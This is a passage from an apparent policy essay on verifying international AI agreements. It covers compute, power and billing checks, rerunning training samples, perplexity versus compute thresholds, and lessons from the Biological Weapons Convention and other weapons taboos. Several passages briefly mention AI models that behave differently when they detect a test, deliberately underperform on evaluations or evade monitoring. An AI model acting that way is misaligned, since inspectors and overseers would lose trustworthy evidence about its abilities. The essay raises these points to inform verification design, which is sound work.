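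Countries rarely agree to limit their arms, partly because any agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, and each state can safely allow only so much. If an agreement needs more openness than a state can safely allow, no inspection plan will work, even when both sides would rather accept the limit than pay for an arms race. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political difficulty for some AI agreements.

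The difficulty eases when satellites can detect violations, as with the long-range missiles that Washington and Moscow limited in 1972. It also eases when inspectors can check compliance while seeing less. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had a very similar first stage and came from a factory at Votkinsk. For years, American inspectors worked at the factory gate without entering the assembly halls. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-rayed part of the load to see which missile it was.

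An equivalent for AI would show how large a training run was without revealing what the developer was training. Companies may be able to accept this. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that they could safely publish basic figures on computing power and training, because the leading American and Chinese developers probably understand each other's methods already. Military data centres would be harder to check. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty might have to cover such work.

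### What inspectors could measure

Chips are the natural place to start checking compliance because, unlike data or algorithms, they are physical objects, and their few manufacturers know how many they have sold. Inspectors could compare those sales with a count of the chips at each data centre.

Electricity use roughly indicates how hard the chips are working. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. Large sites already have power meters, and infrared cameras can find undeclared sites by their heat. However, a climate simulation can use as much power as a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors would confuse the two.

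Cloud companies keep records for billing, including which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much data moved between the chips. In one experiment, software trained on such records identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in that experiment were not trying to disguise anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who were.

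Chip counts, power readings and billing records are poor evidence of what a finished model can do, so inspectors might test it directly. A test can reveal a dangerous ability regardless of how the developer produced it. But Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Dong, who studies international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concludes that checks have to continue after a model is certified at release.

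Employees could report violations that no monitoring instrument covers, such as a secret site or an order to falsify records. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware checks. It also warns that developers' self-reports do not replace outside verification, but governments currently have little besides those reports. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) likewise write that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

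### One claim, from declaration to finding

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a set number of operations, and a country declares that it has had none. It would submit a list of its data centres, the chips in each, and the training runs its developers had carried out.

Inspectors would first check whether the list of declared data centres was complete, since nuclear inspections in Iraq showed that checking only declared sites is not enough. They would compare the list with chip makers' sales, visit the sites to count chips, and place seals on the equipment. Intelligence agencies would look for large data centres that were not on the list.

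The chip count puts a ceiling on how much computing the country could have done. Inspectors could then do a subtraction like the one in nuclear accounting:

unexplained computing = (chips × operations per second × time) − (declared training + declared other work + idle capacity)

It would be hard to verify that chips were being used for work other than training. Developers use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, which engineers call inference, and a popular service may use more computing than a training run. Inspectors would therefore need evidence that chips declared for inference were not training a model. Network traffic could help, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange data with each other.

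Inspectors could check declared training runs by repeating small parts of them. A developer normally saves copies of a model at intervals during training. It could give inspectors a hash of each copy, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, along with hashes of the code and data it used. Later, the inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from one saved copy, and see whether it produced the next. If the developer had altered its records in the meantime, they would no longer match the hashes.

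A modest sample can be enough. As an illustration, suppose a developer had falsified 1% of the intervals. If inspectors reran 300 of them, the chance of including at least one false interval would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

To rerun training, however, someone has to load the developer's code, data and model onto a machine, and neither side would want a rival's inspectors to leave with copies. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that releases only the result of each check. An article in Lawfare explains the underlying technique, in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to another that the result is genuine without revealing the data. The two governments would still have to trust the building and its hardware, but under the proposal they would examine these together before any secrets went in.

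A mismatch would not prove cheating, because chips fail, staff lose records, and rounding can make repeated calculations on AI chips differ slightly. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, take more samples and, if doubts remained, request access to the site. The treaty's governing body would then decide whether the country had resolved the question or broken the rule.

A match would show that a declared run had stayed within the limit, but the country could still have carried out an undeclared run elsewhere. Inspectors could therefore conclude only that they had found no larger run at the sites they knew about. How much assurance that gave would depend on the chip count, the intelligence agencies and the whistleblowers.

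### A threshold that moves

An illustrative calculation shows how visible a forbidden run might be. Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 25 times what OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the developer achieves 40% of that speed in practice, and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

chips needed = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 160,000

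At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 225 megawatts, which is 1,500 times BLOOM's average. That much power use would be hard to hide from satellites or a power company.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing, which Epoch AI calls a gain in software efficiency. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year. At that rate, the computing needed for a given result would fall by two-thirds each year.

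| To train an equally capable model | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips, for 90 days | 160,000 | 54,000 | 18,000 |
| Power | 225 MW | 75 MW | 25 MW |

A 25-megawatt site is much less conspicuous, and many more companies could afford one. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. If efficiency only doubled each year, the developer would still need 40,000 chips after two years.

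An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each cut would bring in more companies and sites. Governments would have to agree on every cut or agree in advance on a formula that lowers the threshold automatically. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because nobody expects the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium to fall by two-thirds every year.

An agreement that used a compute threshold would also face pressure to raise it. The European Union's AI law places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, and some experts want to raise it to 10²⁶. That would keep the law focused on the leading developers, but it would also exempt models that later became as capable as those the law was written to cover.

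The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would slow gains in efficiency, but it would be much harder to verify than the limit it protects, because some of that research needs only a small cluster of chips and a few good ideas. Harack and colleagues instead assume that algorithms will improve rapidly and that developers will be able to split training across distant sites. They therefore accept that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

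### What the studies conclude

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) appears to be the first detailed comparison of nuclear and AI verification. It covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet limits on missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. However, those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violation, and successful cheating would not appear in the record. Earlier, weaker systems missed major violations.

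Baker concluded from this history that an AI treaty need not face harder problems than the ones nuclear inspectors had managed. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Baker roughly estimated that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. But to prepare, governments would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what was on them, and would have to start a limited inspection system early so that they could expand it in a crisis.

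Baker's optimism depends on considering only training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips and is checked by mechanisms on the chips themselves. It also depends on the assumption that ordinary chips cannot be used to get around the rules. Baker does not examine whether governments would want such a treaty, but notes that in 2023 most gave AI security a fairly low priority.

Even under their harsher assumptions about algorithms, scattered training and secret government work, Harack and colleagues judged that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. States could not yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain difficult to verify even then, because a drone moves around and its software is a military secret.

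Ansari is more cautious about the equipment. The study rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. One is a counter on each chip that records how many operations the chip has performed. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. A more secure design would put a separate processor in a sealed case between the AI chip and the outside world. Ansari cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, or roughly five to eight years in all.

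The plan by Harack and colleagues might be quicker because it adds monitoring equipment to data centres without waiting for new chips to replace old ones. The equipment still has to be built, though, and Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last, because governments can require a new feature in every advanced chip only while a few companies make them all. Ansari also argues that the equipment only has to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, and need not prevent it.

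| Method | What works now | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Showing which customers use many chips, and for how long | Covering companies' own data centres and customers who use several providers |
| Software that identifies training | Recognising training when the customer cooperates | Recognising it when the customer tries to disguise it |
| Power meters and infrared images | Finding large sites | Telling AI training from other heavy computing |
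| Rerunning samples of training | Small pilots | Use in a large data centre without exposing secrets |
| Counters on chips | Counters designed for engineers | Secure versions, in enough chips to matter |
| A jointly verified data centre | Nothing at full scale | Design, construction and the trust of both sides |

In November 2026, a group that included American and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss three approaches that could complement each other, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Visits and interviews with staff would fit under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and the monitoring of chips and power under infrastructure. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. The paper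 matters partly because Chinese researchers helped write it, and Beijing is unlikely to accept inspection methods that only Americans have designed. Dong complains that current safety evaluations depend mainly on standards written by American institutions for American companies. Dong also thinks governments are wrong to try to rebuild trust before cooperating, since Cold War inspections worked without much trust.

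These studies agree more than their tone suggests. Inspectors could find a huge training run in a known data centre fairly soon, if the host country let them in. They could not yet show that a country was following detailed rules about how it used its chips. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to start with coarse limits, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs. Better algorithms weaken this kind of limit fastest.

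### What an agreement should limit

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research. They warned that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country would slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement's site lists 1,171 signatories, while IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the number at more than 1,300. The statement asked for the means to slow down but not for a slowdown itself, which may be why so many senior people could sign it.

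One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. On 22 November another signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, made a proposal of this kind. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests measuring models by how well they predict text they have not seen.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. To test it afterwards, researchers record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next:

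loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing a coin toss each time. Better models score lower on both. Pachocki expects powerful new abilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

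Limiting perplexity instead of compute avoids part of the problem with compute limits. In the example above, a developer could match a 160,000-chip model with 18,000 chips two years later. If the gain came from better pretraining, both models would have about the same perplexity, so the limit would not have to change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from METR that perplexity is a better guide than compute for this reason.

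However, the scores are not directly comparable between companies. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but the companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

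Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and another signatory of the July letter, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a general measure of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

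Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

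OpenAI's record supports the complaint about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. By this measure, OpenAI made little progress from 2023 to late 2025, even though its models improved enormously. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss gains from having models reason longer before they answer.

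Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts it would hold exactly, since companies facing a cap would put more effort into improving their models in other ways.

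Pachocki and Kaplan agree more than this exchange suggests, because Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they would be harder for a foreign inspector to check. A model can deliberately do badly on a test, and only the developer really knows how much its researchers rely on AI.

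A treaty limit based on perplexity would be hard to verify. Satellites can find a 225-megawatt data centre, but nobody can measure a model's perplexity from outside. An inspector would need access to the pretrained model, which companies rarely share. A limit on training operations is easier to verify, but the models that fall under it become more capable each year. An agreement would probably have to use compute to decide which training runs to examine, and then test the models they produce.

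The exchange did show that the companies were willing to give up some secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help OpenAI's competitors but published them anyway, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. Both companies chose what to reveal, which is much easier than letting in a rival's inspectors.

### A trial that could settle the question

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two of the small trials that have started. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot that records traffic between Nvidia chips and repeats some of their calculations to check what the chips were doing. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has installed monitoring equipment on racks of chips in a research cluster and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The results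 should provide some of the evidence Ansari found missing on how well the methods work against deliberate deception.

Neither pilot can show whether rival governments would accept the methods. The best precedent for such acceptance is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and the next month Americans measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. The two governments then agreed on rules for measuring explosions at each other's test sites, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

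An AI version could use two data centres with a few thousand chips each, one in the United States and one in China, and a training limit scaled down to match. The two sides would take turns as host. The host would conduct a mix of permitted and forbidden training runs, try to disguise the forbidden ones, and hand its records to the visiting inspectors. The inspectors would state which runs had broken the limit before the host revealed the answers. If they caught 30 out of 30 disguised violations, both governments could be about 95% confident that the method missed fewer than one in ten violations of that kind. The governments would also have to count false accusations, because inspectors who regularly accused innocent companies would soon lose access.

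Afterwards, each host's security service would report what the visitors could have learned beyond the size of the runs. If inspectors caught nearly every violation and learned little else, Harack and colleagues would be right that the trade-off is manageable in data centres. If they caught violations only by examining the models closely, inspections under a treaty would have to be limited to counting chips.

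The data centre trial would not show whether anyone could find a secret site. To test this, a third country could let a team set up a cluster of about 25 megawatts somewhere on its territory and challenge both governments to find it. Failure to find it would be more damaging than a poor result in the data centre trial, because better equipment at declared sites would not help inspectors locate secret ones.

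## Whether norms hold without inspection

Governments are unlikely to have secure ways of inspecting AI data centres for some years, so their first commitments on AI will probably be promises that nobody can check. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the best available test of whether such promises hold. It has been in force for half a century without inspectors, and one of its founders broke it on an enormous scale.

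### From Nixon's renunciation to the treaty

The American biological weapons programme was at the height of its success when President Nixon ended it, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, write that he gave up a laboratory in Maryland, an open-air testing site in Utah, and a factory in Arkansas that loaded germs into bombs and spray tanks. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army destroyed its whole stock over the next three years, though research on defence continued.

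American officials said publicly that germ weapons were unpredictable. They also reasoned that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that American germ weapons might encourage poorer countries to build their own. The United States therefore gave up little by renouncing germ weapons.

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical weapons as well but gave way in 1971, and that August it and the United States submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and the United States did not press for them, partly because it thought the weapons had little military value. A member that suspected another of violating the treaty could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

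### Twenty years of Soviet cheating

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. They set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories whose work on vaccines and medicines hid their work for the military. Biopreparat and the armed forces' laboratories together employed perhaps 60,000 people at their height. Soviet scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war and bred strains that resisted antibiotics.

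In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the deaths at more than 100, while a 1994 study by Matthew Meselson and colleagues confirmed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected a breach of the treaty but could not prove it without access to the site, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

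Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the visits stopped within a few years, before foreigners had seen the main military laboratories. Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that the programme existed.

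The lack of inspections also left Moscow with a false picture of Washington. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme until he visited their old sites in December 1991, even though Nixon and his successors had by then kept the promise for 22 years. Wasil and colleagues conclude from the BWC's history that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification as its foundation.

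### The protocol Washington rejected

BWC members began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed wording into a 218-page compromise. Under it, states would declare some of their laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit a selection of them, and members could request an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001) that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed the text by 25 July. That day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. The Acronym Institute reported that he also rejected the idea of any legally binding protocol, which shocked many delegates.

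The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives Washington's reasons:

- Nobody could list all the relevant sites. There were thousands in the United States alone, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. The ingredients of chemical weapons, by contrast, come from a limited number of recognisable plants.
- Inspectors would visit a sample of a sample, mostly in countries that were unlikely to be making weapons.
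- Even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce accurate or complete information.
- Companies and biodefence laboratories might lose secrets, and competitors or hostile governments could make false accusations that were expensive to refute.

To illustrate the sampling problem, suppose 10,000 sites in a country could make biological weapons, the government declared 500 of them, and inspectors visited 50 a year. Even if the government picked the declared sites at random, any one site would have only a 0.5% chance of a visit each year. A government with a secret laboratory would leave it off the list.

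Pearson and colleagues replied that several American objections had no basis in the text. They also argued that the protocol did not need to catch every violator by itself, because together with export controls, defences against disease and the threat of a response, it would make cheating look riskier and less useful. They noted that the United States had submitted only 16 of more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain. Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, had explained the government's position to Congress two weeks before the rejection. At the same hearing, James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, testified that completing the protocol, though it was imperfect, would improve American security.

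In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ factory in Nevada, the latter from commercially available equipment. Officials described both as defensive research. The factory supports Mahley's claim that inspectors could miss a weapons site, and the bomb may help explain why Washington did not want inspections.

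Washington was probably right that routine visits would catch few violators. But it judged the protocol against a standard that no inspection system could meet, when the alternative was no inspections at all. It also promised new ideas within months but never offered a plan as broad as the protocol. The talks might have failed even with American support, because some delegations wanted the protocol to abolish the supplier groups, which Washington and its allies would not accept.

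### Another attempt, and an AI proposal

The members put verification back on their agenda only in 2022, when they created a working group whose last scheduled session is in December 2026. The group's draft report proposes that the 2027 review conference set up another group to study compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a clear consensus on creating this new group, but not on what it should do. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Some other members also wanted it to check whether countries are sharing biology for peaceful purposes, as the treaty requires.

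By late August members had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They can still reopen all of it if they cannot agree on the rest, and Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. If the December session succeeds, members will have agreed to discuss verification again, 25 years after the first protocol collapsed. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that any new bodies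 will need money, expertise and political support to be useful.

President Trump had seemed to offer a faster route. On 23 September 2025 he promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a campaign to enforce the treaty, using a new AI verification system "that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) saw a meaningful change of tone from a country that had long resisted verification, and noted that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

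AI could help monitor compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention by searching scientific publications for signs of secret work, or by comparing the yearly reports that members submit. But biology is dual-use, so unusual data would rarely settle whether a country was cheating, and someone would still need permission to visit the laboratory. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to.

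Little has come of the proposal. American officials briefed some delegations and held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that AI could help countries complete their reports and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he didn't mention verification until his final paragraph and did not connect it to AI there. The United States submitted no working paper on the subject to that month's talks. CBW Events describes American positions on wording and funding at the August 2026 session, but no plan for an AI system. A year after Trump's speech, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological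 weapons.

### How much the norm explains

The BWC's supporters can point out that, despite the Soviet programme, few states are known to have sought biological weapons since 1972. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, and South Africa both ran secret programmes that later ended. The State Department has more recently accused Russia and North Korea of having programmes, which both deny. No government openly defends having such weapons, whereas most nuclear-armed states display their missiles in parades or publish their nuclear doctrines. Denial makes the weapons less useful militarily, since a government cannot threaten an enemy with a weapon it claims not to have, and its army can hardly train openly to use one.

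Sceptics attribute the record to the nature of biological weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that they are easy to make but hard to use, and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. Lewis is wrong that they have been used only in two small attacks on civilians, because the Japanese army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. But one Japanese operation in 1942 reportedly made thousands of Japan's own soldiers ill, which supports Lewis's point about the risk to the attacker.

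But limited usefulness cannot be the whole explanation. In the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and advanced biology, yet the United States destroyed its germ weapons while the Soviet Union spent two decades improving its own. The norm probably made it easier for governments with little interest in the weapons to forgo them. The Soviet government thought they were worth having, and the norm made it hide its program but did not stop it.

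### Taboos on nuclear and chemical weapons

Violations of a norm against using a weapon are easier to detect than violations of a norm against possessing one, because an attack is much harder to hide than a laboratory. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied why the United States had not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Fear of retaliation does not fully explain it, since North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons and American leaders accepted defeat there without using theirs. Tannenwald also found officials who resented the taboo. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to break it down, which suggests he regarded it as a real constraint.

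There were also practical reasons for restraint. Scientists who studied nuclear strikes in Vietnam for the Pentagon found few suitable targets and warned that the other side might eventually use nuclear weapons too. Ordinary Americans don't seem to feel the taboo strongly. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), about 60% approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. If a taboo restrains American presidents, it probably works through officials and allies more than through voters.

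Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that gas is not obviously crueller than high explosive and that the taboo owes much to historical accident. Governments agreed to ban gas shells in 1899, before any army had used them. They broke the ban in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States kept large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield.

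Fear of retaliation explains much of that restraint. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. All three attacked people who could not retaliate in kind, as Syria did later. But many other armies since 1945 have fought enemies who had no chemical weapons and still not used gas, even when they could have made it. Gas has become less useful against well-equipped troops, but it still works against unprotected guerrillas and civilians, so the taboo probably explains part of the restraint.

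### What statistical studies add

Researchers who compare a treaty's members with non-members face a selection problem. If 90 out of 100 countries had no interest in nuclear weapons and joined the NPT, while the ten that wanted a bomb stayed out, no member would pursue a bomb and every non-member would, even though the treaty had changed nobody's behaviour.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each government was to make international commitments, then compared NPT members with non-members that had similar preferences. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

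This is better evidence than a simple count, but a government's general willingness to sign treaties is only a rough guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb. Only about twenty countries have ever seriously pursued one, so reclassifying a few cases might change the result. The study also cannot separate the norm's effect from the effect of inspections, because NPT membership brings both.

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies covering a much broader range of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects, but most treaties on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects did not. Of the features negotiators could choose, only enforcement mechanisms appeared to make those other treaties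 more effective.

That finding weakens the case for voluntary AI rules, but it does not prove that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it work, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties seemed to work more through socialisation and norms than through slow legal processes.

### What to expect of AI promises

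The history of weapons suggests asking two questions about any AI promise that nobody inspects: how much a government or company would gain by breaking it, and whether others would notice. The Soviet programme offered its leaders a large perceived gain and could be kept secret for years. A nuclear attack would be obvious at once. On that basis, some AI commitments look much safer than others:

| Commitment | Gain from breaking it | Would others notice? | Likely record without inspection |
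|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions | Small | Probably not | Good |
| Not using AI to attack power grids | Large in a war | Usually, but the attacker could deny it | Poor in a war |
| Not training models above a size limit | Large | Not if the site was small or well hidden | Poor |
| Publishing a safety report with each new model | Small | Yes | Fairly good |
| Pausing when a model seems too dangerous | Very large | Only in part | Poor |

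States have made few AI promises specific enough to test these predictions, although the UN's cyber norms support the expectation about power grids. Companies have a longer record. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including safety testing and the protection of model weights, and nine more companies later joined them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a low score has poor security or has good security that it did not disclose.

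Companies have been better at keeping promises to publish, though they often publish late. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks by February 2025, and four more signed later. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with such policies. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before publishing its safety report, and xAI published its report on Grok 4 about a month after launching the model that July.

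Promises that required more sacrifice have fared worse. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence. *Fortune* reported the next year that the team doing this research had never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded the team. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

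Anthropic did keep another burdensome promise. In May 2025, though no law required it, the company applied stricter security and filters to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or similar weapons. Voluntary commitments have also made safety policies and reports a normal part of releasing a model, which gave lawmakers an existing practice to build on. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

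### Separating norms from self-interest

Researchers could test the effect of California's law by scoring companies on the same promises before and after it took effect in January 2026, and comparing large developers with the smaller ones it exempts. If large developers improve much more, the threat of fines probably adds something that a norm alone does not. Separate scores for the promises outsiders can check and those they can't would show how much each company's compliance depends on being observed.

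For states, the most informative cases are governments that wanted a weapon, believed they could hide it, and still decided against it. Such decisions leave few public traces, so historians need minutes of the meetings. Tannenwald could use American records, but Russia keeps its main biological weapons archives closed. Lawsuits and whistleblowers may open AI companies' records sooner than governments open theirs. If minutes showed that executives turned down a profitable and easily hidden step because they had promised not to take it, that would be good evidence that an AI norm can hold without inspectors.

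## Whether rivals can be brought into an agreement

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so an agreement without both governments would leave most of the danger in place. The United States had a similar problem with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. Moscow rejected a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under international control, but in the 1960s it accepted an American proposal that the two countries stop others from getting the bomb.

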